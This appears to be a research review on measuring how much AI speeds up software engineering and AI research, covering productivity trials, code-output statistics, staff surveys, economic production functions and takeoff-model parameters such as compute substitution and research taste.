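TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much speedup the experiment missed because some tasks and developers were absent from it. The measured speedup was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. Assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that they resembled the cases in the data where AI helped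 most, TFD estimated a speedup of 20%. But one participant told METR that they avoided tasks that take AI 2 hours and a person 20 hours. If the missing tasks were like that, nothing in the data resembles them, so reweighting the observed tasks cannot recover the true speedup.

### Code produced

Companies can measure how much code their engineers produce without running an experiment. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

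AI may write longer code for the same task, which would inflate Anthropic's figure of an eightfold rise in output per person. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who used that figure to estimate the effect on research output, looked at ten developers from METR's first trial. They wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8 by these factors gives between 3.1 and 6.6. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Over the next two quarters, output rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level.

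A study by He and colleagues used records from January 2024 to April 2026 for 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use had not changed. The estimated gain from AI was 12% at the start and grew with use to 46% by April 2026.

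The estimated gain depends on the comparison used. When He and colleagues modelled the gain as a one-time increase, the simplest method gave 42%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, and the stricter methods treat that rise as a company-wide change over time instead of an effect of AI.

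The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. But the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Engineers did not reverse changes at a higher rate, which is mild evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

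Counting finished software gives much smaller gains than counting code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. For the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they estimated these effects:

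| What they counted | Factor after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A forecaster could take either 17.3 or 1.3 from the same study as the effect of AI on coding. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work that AI does not speed up, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from one stage and human effort at the next. At that elasticity, if a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, even unlimited code would raise that output by only 26%. They also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use.

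Releases also measure value imperfectly, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. The factors average each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as busy ones. Among users of agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. Engineers at an AI company probably resemble the most active quarter.

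The two field studies suggest different reasons why the gains grow. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, but could not separate the effects of new models from the general rise in use. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release, and found that their gains levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The difference matters when extrapolating uplift from AI capability, because gains from practice should slow once everyone has practised, whereas gains from better models can continue for as long as the models improve.

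Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each pull request that OpenAI had merged into the public repository for Codex, its coding agent. It then added up the estimated hours for each working day of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of working days, compared with 2% a year before. The 2% figure comes from only 101 working days, and the share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, so the clearest rise came in 2026.

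For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Even perfect estimates would measure only the time saved on the new work, like the factor of 3 in the engineer example. Epoch AI therefore treats its result as an upper bound on the time that AI saves.

### Value, and engineers in place of AI

Nobody records the value of an engineer's week, so researchers ask people to estimate how much AI has changed it. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. Their median estimate was that AI had sped up their tasks by a factor of 3. METR also asked three different questions about how much AI had raised the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.

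In one of the three questions, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. In another, it asked how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work alone. METR expected the number of copies to be larger, because several people have to coordinate, but found no clear difference. Respondents may not have thought through what the questions meant.

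METR gives several reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

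In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think of new tasks they took on because of AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

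Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what a fourfold gain would mean. On one reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose the benefit of AI if all its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour. Getting extra hours from the same people avoids the work of coordinating a larger team, so in the example above this definition gives 2.2, whereas one based on hiring gives 2.7. Asking managers how large a speedup would make up for losing AI is much clearer than asking "how much more productive are you?", and they could answer by considering what they would give up.

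### The disappearing control group

Uplift compares what engineers do with AI to what they would do without it. Work without AI is getting harder to observe because engineers do less of it. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and one employee had not written any code for about five months.

Having such an engineer work without AI for a month would no longer show what they would have achieved if AI had never existed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Willison quotes Nate Rush, who helped run METR's first trial, as saying that developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at programming without it. If so, a trial would measure a larger speedup even though AI had not improved.

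Suppose an engineer finished 10 tasks a week before AI, finishes 30 with it now, and would finish only 8 if it disappeared tomorrow. The uplift is 3 relative to the engineer's output before AI, and 3.75 relative to what the engineer could do without AI now. If another year out of practice at working without AI reduced the 8 to 6, the second figure would rise to 5 even though the engineer still finished 30 tasks a week.

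A forecasting model probably needs to compare engineers who use AI with the same engineers before they used it, because the model's historical rate of progress comes from years when engineers wrote their own code. No experiment on today's engineers can make that comparison. In early 2025, researchers could measure coding uplift once they had agreed on the tasks. A year later, under the same definition, its value was largely a matter of judgement.

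METR has listed several designs that could replace its trial. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to go without AI for a few days. With fixed tasks, like the JavaScript server, developers can't hold back work, but results from someone else's small project are weak evidence about an engineer's own job. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from choosing between tasks, but even more would refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise.

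Other study designs don't need volunteers. METR is considering automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents, which would show what the AI did, but someone would still have to estimate how long a person would have taken. Demirer and colleagues used developers from a year earlier as their control group because many developers who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately. This worked for tools adopted in 2025, but a study of 2027 would have to take its control group from 2026, when most developers already had agents.

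METR also suggests asking people what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them, which would give respondents a reason to answer carefully. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay. It would be better to ask employers, who receive most of the benefit.

Researchers could also compare each AI with its predecessor. A company could give some engineers the new model and leave others on last year's for a few weeks, and few would refuse. Researchers could then multiply the yearly gains together, much as statisticians link price indices from year to year. Errors would accumulate, and the mix of tasks would change each year, but this would measure growth in uplift directly, and nobody would have to code without AI.

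### Does a constant bias matter?

The AI Futures Project argues for using staff surveys despite these problems. It accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but notes that the surveyed figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Unless the bias grew a lot in that time, uplift minus 1 must have doubled more than three times.

Whether this works depends on what stays constant. Let *u* be the true uplift and *r* the reported one, and suppose that people exaggerate the gain above 1 by a fixed factor *k*:

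$$r - 1 = k\,(u - 1)$$

The factor *k* then cancels out of the growth rate, so the true gain, like the reported one, doubled about every two months.

Now suppose that people exaggerate the whole uplift by a fixed factor, so that *r* = *ku*. If *k* is 1.2, the true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.33, and the gain above 1 grew 56-fold, doubling about every five weeks. In METR's first trial, developers overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figures by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.7. The first is below 1, so the gain starts out negative and has no doubling time.

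If the exaggeration of the gain stayed constant, the true growth was therefore at least as fast as the reported growth. The true growth could be slower only if the exaggeration increased.

Reported uplift may well have grown faster than the value of the work, even if everyone answered honestly. Suppose the engineer who divides the week between documents and pull requests reports the time saved on the new week's work. When AI makes pull requests twice as fast, the reported uplift is 1.5 and value rises by a factor of 1.41. When AI makes them five times as fast, the reported uplift is 3 and the factor for value is 2.24. The reported gain above 1 has then grown fourfold, but the gain in value only threefold. If this took seven months, the reported gain would double every 3.5 months and the gain in value every 4.4 months.

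The two Anthropic surveys also asked different groups of people, which alone could have changed the bias. Growth is slower when measured from a different starting point. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic reported a gain of 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.

METR's survey avoids the change of respondents, because it used the same question to ask the same people about March 2025 and March 2026. The following doubling times all refer to uplift minus 1:

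| Evidence | Earlier figure | Later figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, the surveys used by the forecasters | 1.25 | 4 | 2 months |
| Anthropic staff, starting from August 2025 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 months |
| Code merged per person at Anthropic, late 2025 to spring 2026 | 2.5 | 8 | 2.7 months |
| METR's respondents, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 | 2 | 7 months |

The count of merged code is useful because it does not depend on anyone's opinion, and it is evidence of fast growth at Anthropic. But it would overstate the growth in value if engineers have used the extra capacity for less and less important work. The slowest growth estimate comes from METR's respondents, but they had to remember how much AI had helped them a year before, and most don't work at a leading AI company. They also expected an uplift of only 2.5 in March 2027, which would mean the doubling time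 had lengthened to about 20 months. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their reports match that forecast.

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 5-month doubling time lies inside this range. With his other settings unchanged, a doubling time of 7 months would delay the Automated Coder by about 8 months, and a doubling time of 2 months would bring it forward by about a year.

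## From faster coding to faster research progress

Takeoff models need the research speedup, the factor by which AI assistance accelerates progress in AI software as a whole. It is the pace of progress with AI's help divided by the pace the same company would manage at the same time, with the same staff and chips, without that help.

Faster coding raises this factor by less than the coding speedup itself. Researchers also decide what to try and interpret the results, and experiments use computing power however quickly someone writes the code. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, ten hours of work shrinks to five and a half, a speedup of about 1.8 before counting the time experiments take to run.

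### Amdahl's law and the compute bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that partial automation can achieve. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

METR's eight-parameter model applies this law to the labour in AI research, with *f* between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. It combines labour with compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. METR's ranges put the exponent on labour between about 0.1 and 0.35. Holding compute fixed, the speedups are:

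| Share of labour automated | Speedup of labour | Research speedup, exponent 0.1 | Research speedup, exponent 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.26 | 2.24 |

So even if all research labour becomes ten times as productive, progress roughly doubles at best. METR describes its parameter values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking people.

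### The conversion in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts from coding alone. It divides coding into many tasks and combines the labour on them with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$L = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -2$$

*G*ᵢ is the human and AI labour on task *i*, and *L* is total coding labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), here one third, so extra labour on some tasks does little to make up for a shortage on others. If AI supplies unlimited labour for half the tasks and people move to the other half, *L* rises 2.8-fold, compared with 2-fold under Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution between tasks.

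The model then combines coding labour with the compute available for experiments, *K*. Measuring both relative to their starting values, the number of useful experiments a company completes is

$$X = \left[a\,K^{\,0.65\rho_x} + (1-a)\,L^{\,0.5\rho_x}\right]^{1/\rho_x}, \qquad \rho_x \approx -0.155$$

The exponent of 0.5 on labour accounts for the diminishing returns from adding coders who work in parallel. A hundred times as many coders achieve only what the original coders would if they worked ten times as fast. A coding uplift of 10 therefore counts as a 3.2-fold increase in speed at this step.

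The value of ρₓ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87. Because this is below 1, even unlimited coding labour can't push progress past a ceiling, which depends on *a*. The forecasters' 90% interval for progress with unlimited coding labour runs from 2.0 to 201 times the normal rate. The middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale is about 20, and these are the results for a tenfold coding uplift with compute fixed:

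| Ceiling with unlimited coding labour | Research speedup from a coding uplift of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 201 | 1.9 |

Finally, the model calculates research effort by multiplying *X* by research taste, which is researchers' skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. These speedups are for a fixed level of taste.

Each setting makes a claim that someone could try to check:

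| Setting | Value | What it claims | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between coding tasks | −2 | Tasks left to people hold back the rest | Tracking a company's coding output as AI takes over more tasks |
| Discount for parallel work | about 0.5 | Quadrupling the coders is like doubling their speed | Giving the same problem to larger and larger teams |
| Discount for extra compute | 0.65 | Ten times the compute is worth 4.5 times as much | Assigning compute budgets to teams at random |
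| Substitution between coding and compute | −0.155 | Each can replace some of the other, up to a ceiling | Changing both by large factors |

The nearest measurement of substitution between coding tasks is Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity of 0.25. This is close to the model's value of one third, but it describes substitution between code and later human work, such as review, rather than between coding tasks.

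For experiments, the forecasters asked AI researchers how much progress would slow if they had a tenth of the compute. Answers collected for AI 2027 imply that it would be about 2.7 times slower, and the formula above gives the same figure with a ceiling of 20. The answers are judgements, but a company could measure the slowdown by running some teams on a tenth of their usual compute for a few months.

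The ceiling is harder to measure because no company will have unlimited coding labour. Someone could measure progress with ten or a hundred times as much labour and extend the curve, but their estimate of the ceiling would depend on the formula they chose. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Their scenario included AI that designs better experiments, which should allow a larger speedup than coding alone, yet the top of their range is about a tenth of the forecasters' 201.

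### Can labour replace compute?

METR's Cobb-Douglas formula has an elasticity of 1, so it puts no ceiling on the research speedup. Eli Lifland rejected it for the AI Futures Model because it implies that a fixed number of people with unlimited compute would make unlimited progress. METR finds this less absurd, since unlimited compute might produce superintelligence within weeks. METR also says that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. Over that range, having a ceiling makes little difference. A hundredfold increase in coding labour speeds up research 2.1-fold with a ceiling of 20, and 2.4-fold under a Cobb-Douglas formula with the same starting slope.

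An elasticity far from 1 would matter much more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, the elasticity determines how much they shift from staff to compute as compute gets cheaper relative to wages:

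$$\ln\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant}$$

Compute became much cheaper, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity σ was 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

But researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the newest models, and the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of arithmetic operations, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

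The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research compute differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

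The elasticity, σ, determines whether AI labour could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu consider this plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improves, which they think is unlikely. The AI Futures Model has an elasticity below 1 but can still produce an explosion, because taste multiplies the number of experiments and is not subject to the ceiling.

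Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, a company could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers could rule out an elasticity of substitution near zero, at which doubling only one input would add almost nothing. They couldn't settle finer questions, such as whether there is a ceiling of 20 or no ceiling. In the AI Futures formula with a ceiling of 20, doubling the coders adds 13% to progress, doubling the compute adds 32%, and doubling both adds 51%. A Cobb-Douglas formula, which has no ceiling, gives 50% for doubling both when it matches the 13% and the 32%. Managers would have to answer to within one percentage point to distinguish the two formulas.

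### Limits to working in parallel

With the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5, having a million times as many coders is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that any fixed exponent holds over such a range. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements.

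Trammell therefore adds another variable, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows people or AI agents to divide research and put the results together. Research effort is limited either by the number of researchers or by how many the technology can usefully absorb, whichever is smaller. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard models are right.
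- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being researched, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it only improves fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing progress to keep accelerating.

AI research has two limits of this kind. Some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. This should be easier for AI agents, which can start with identical knowledge and share everything they produce. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this.

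The AI Futures Model limits what coding labour can do with a given amount of compute, but it has no limit when labour and compute grow together, which is the case Trammell objects to. To measure the limit, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Researchers could then observe the number of agents at which progress levels off and check whether 0.5 is a reasonable exponent, at least for small problems.

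### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Research effort turns into software efficiency through the growth equation given earlier, *dS*/*dt* = *S*^(1−β) × *R*, which comes from the economist Charles Jones. Suppose that software efficiency would triple every year without AI, and that AI permanently doubles research effort. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast. If β is above zero, it then gradually returns to its old pace, because the company reaches the harder ideas sooner. The lasting benefit is a lead over where the company would have been:

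| β | Eventual gain in software efficiency | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 15 months |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 25 months |
| 0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The AI 2027 timeline model in effect used a β of zero, which its makers had not realised. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, correcting this and lowering the speedups expected from early AI made the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder about two years later. Adding experiment compute made it another year later.

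Forecasters can estimate β from two growth rates. If software efficiency grows steadily, research effort must be growing β times as fast, so

$$\beta = \frac{\text{growth rate of research effort}}{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives a β of 1. They also list other estimates of software progress, and with the same growth in effort these imply very different values:

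| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, the largest models | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 0.5 |

β therefore inherits all the conventions involved in measuring software efficiency. METR's model uses a range of 0.3 to 1, which would exclude the two slowest estimates in the table.

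The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the average growth of researchers, experiment compute and AI agents, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and chips about 3.3-fold. There are no public figures for spending on agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown much faster recently.

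Software efficiency may also have grown partly because compute grew, as the LSTM experiments suggest. If so, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, these estimates overstate what research would yield with a fixed stock of chips, because they include gains that depended on extra chips.

Cunningham and colleagues used their β of 1 to check whether AI is already improving fast enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. By their figures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. With a β of 1, research effort must also grow 2.7-fold to keep progress steady, or about 15% per ECI point. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising.

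The comparison is sensitive to β, but forecasters can't change β without changing other values too. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, β would be about 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But with training compute also growing fivefold a year, the ECI would have risen by about 25 points a year, and it actually rose by 16.6. Lowering the 6.5 to match the actual rise brings the threshold back up to 11%. This is above the estimated 9%, so the conclusion that AI can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself still holds, but by a small margin.

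### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI increases a researcher's total output. The simplest version is another Cobb-Douglas formula:

$$\text{output} = \text{code}^{\,c} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-c}$$

Here *c* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. As in the earlier example of documents and pull requests, the best division of time doesn't change when coding gets faster, so the amount of other work stays the same. If *c* is one half, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

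Code and other work might be better or worse substitutes than this formula assumes. If *g* is the speedup per hour of coding and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the best division of time gives an uplift *U* and an increase in code *M* of

$$U = \left[c\,g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-c)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\,\sigma}}{U^{\,\sigma-1}}$$

Anthropic's figure sets *M* to 8, and Kwa solved for the rest:

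| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers write eight times as much of it only when coding is extremely fast, which also frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The effects cancel almost exactly when *M* is near 7.4, which is close to 8.

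The result is much more sensitive to *c*. Kwa chose 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people thought reasonable when asked. A share of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 0.7 gives 4.3. Anthropic could probably settle the value from its records of how researchers used to spend their time.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, that researchers divide their time to maximise research progress, and that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2. If AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but also accounting for AI's wordier code could lower this to around 2.

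Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the eightfold figure covers. The formula doesn't resolve these objections, because its results agree across elasticities only when *M* is 8. Reviewing a sample of Anthropic's old and new code would help more than a better production function.

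Researcher uplift still leaves out compute. Kwa converts it with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

$$\text{research speedup} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in compute})^{0.45}$$

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of 1.8, and a speedup of 2 requires an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. If the same 2.83 is used as the increase in coders' speed in the AI Futures formula, with a ceiling of 20, the research speedup is only 1.4.

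### The comparison nobody can make

A company that has chosen a capability scale can measure how fast its software improves, but it can't observe how fast the software would have improved without AI. Comparing current progress with past progress doesn't isolate AI's effect, because staff, chips and the difficulty of finding new ideas have also changed. Suppose a company is progressing 1.2 times as fast as it used to, but would have slowed to 0.8 times its old pace without AI because ideas are getting harder to find. The research speedup from AI is then 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, while the historical comparison gives only 1.2.

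Researchers also can't compare a company that uses AI with one that doesn't, because every leading developer uses it. Taking AI away from a few teams would show how much those teams depend on it, but they would still benefit from code and discoveries that other teams made with AI. And better research could take months to produce better models.

Comparing a company that uses AI with an otherwise identical one that doesn't might still give the wrong speedup. For example, two companies could have the same staff and chips and a β of 1, but one has used AI for many years to double its research effort. Its software is now twice as efficient as the other's, but both are improving at the same rate because the company with AI is working on harder problems. Comparing their growth rates therefore gives a speedup of 1. But if the company lost its AI, its progress would halve, so the speedup at its current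 level of software is 2. The Jones equation uses this second value, and measuring it would require another company with equally advanced software and no AI.

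## Research taste

In the AI Futures Model, doubling research taste doubles research effort, even when a shortage of compute limits what extra coding can achieve. Once AI has automated coding, the forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast taste improves.

Researchers informally use "taste" to mean a knack that only some colleagues have. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the term for skill at setting research directions and at choosing and interpreting experiments, and it assigns this skill a unit because the simulation requires one.

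### Putting a number on taste

They chose the median researcher at an AI company as the unit, with a taste of 1. They assumed that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, and in December 2025 they put the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. The best of a thousand researchers would then get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one. The 99.9th percentile of a bell curve is about 3.1 standard deviations above the middle, so a researcher *z* standard deviations above the median has

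$$\text{taste} = 3.7^{\,z/3.1}$$

Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

A survey of 12 people gives some support for the shape of this curve. The model assumes that every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so the factor per standard deviation should be the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The typical answers implied a ratio between the two factors of 1.01 if "the top" means the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it means the best of 100, both close to the expected 1. The modeller who reported this advised taking it "with a huge grain of salt", and the answers are opinions about researchers, not measurements of what they achieve.

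AI moves along the same curve. Its distance from the median researcher, in standard deviations, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and the formula continues past the best human:

| Standard deviations above the median | How rare among people | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 1 in 10 | 1.7 |
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 13 |
| 9 | 1 in 9 quintillion | 45 |

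Kwa, commenting on the model, rounded 3.1 to 3, which gives 3.7³ or about 50 for the last row. He had "no idea" whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median could find research ideas that are 50 times better. Finding one such person would take the combined population of about a billion Earths, so the number is defined only by the formula and not by a rank that anyone could hold. Small changes to the human estimate also have larger effects further from the median. In August 2026, Lifland raised the value for top researchers from 3.7 to 4, which turns Kwa's 50 into 64.

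One of the modellers replied that the model also limits how high taste can go, so the exponential is a good approximation only around the human range. This moderates the most extreme values. But nobody has observed taste far beyond the human range, so there is no more evidence for the limits than for the exponential.

Kwa also questioned how the model combines individual researchers' taste. In the model, a company's taste is the average across its researchers, and the AI's choices replace those of researchers with worse taste. An AI with median taste would therefore raise the average only from 1.09 to 1.23. The best of 1,000 researchers contributes only about 0.3% of the total, although in reality that person may decide what hundreds of others work on. The modellers had planned to replace the average with something else but ran out of time.

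Another reader objected that taste is accumulated experience with particular kinds of experiment, which becomes less useful as a field moves on to new questions. In the model, AI's taste depends only on effective compute, so it doesn't decline in this way.

The "taste slope" is the rate at which AI's research taste rises as effective compute grows. Lifland's estimate of this slope was 2.1 until August 2026, and Kokotajlo's was 3. These figures make sense if they are the standard deviations gained over roughly a year's growth in effective compute. Kwa's summary instead describes the slope as the gain per doubling of effective compute, but at 2.1 standard deviations per doubling, AI would go from the median researcher to the best of a thousand with less than three times as much effective compute. The December settings imply about 0.4 standard deviations per doubling, or 1.35 per tenfold increase.

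Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a similar guess of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, with "huge error bars". It assumes the same increase also gives three times as many copies of the AI, running 1.25 times as fast. Neither group had measured research taste itself, and the AI Futures Project based its slope on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other metrics.

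### When better taste is enough for an explosion

Better research taste leads to better software, which raises effective compute, which improves AI's taste. The forecasters call this loop a "taste-only singularity" if it keeps accelerating without more chips or better coding.

Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, effective compute doubles whenever software efficiency does. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies research effort by 2^*m*, but it also makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β, because ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of software efficiency changes by a factor of

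$$\frac{2^m}{2^\beta} = 2^{\,m-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β. To see how strongly, the forecasters compare the time that one doubling of taste takes with the time that the previous one took:

$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m - 1}$$

Their median settings appear to be 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, which gives a *b* of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Modest changes in *m* make a big difference. In this table, β stays at 0.315 and the first doubling of taste takes a year:

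| Taste doublings per doubling of effective compute (*m*) | Length of each doubling relative to the last (*b*) | Time for taste to rise 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.248 | 1.21 | 7.5 years |
| 0.315 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.43 | 0.83 | 3.6 years |
| 0.65 | 0.7 | 2.8 years |

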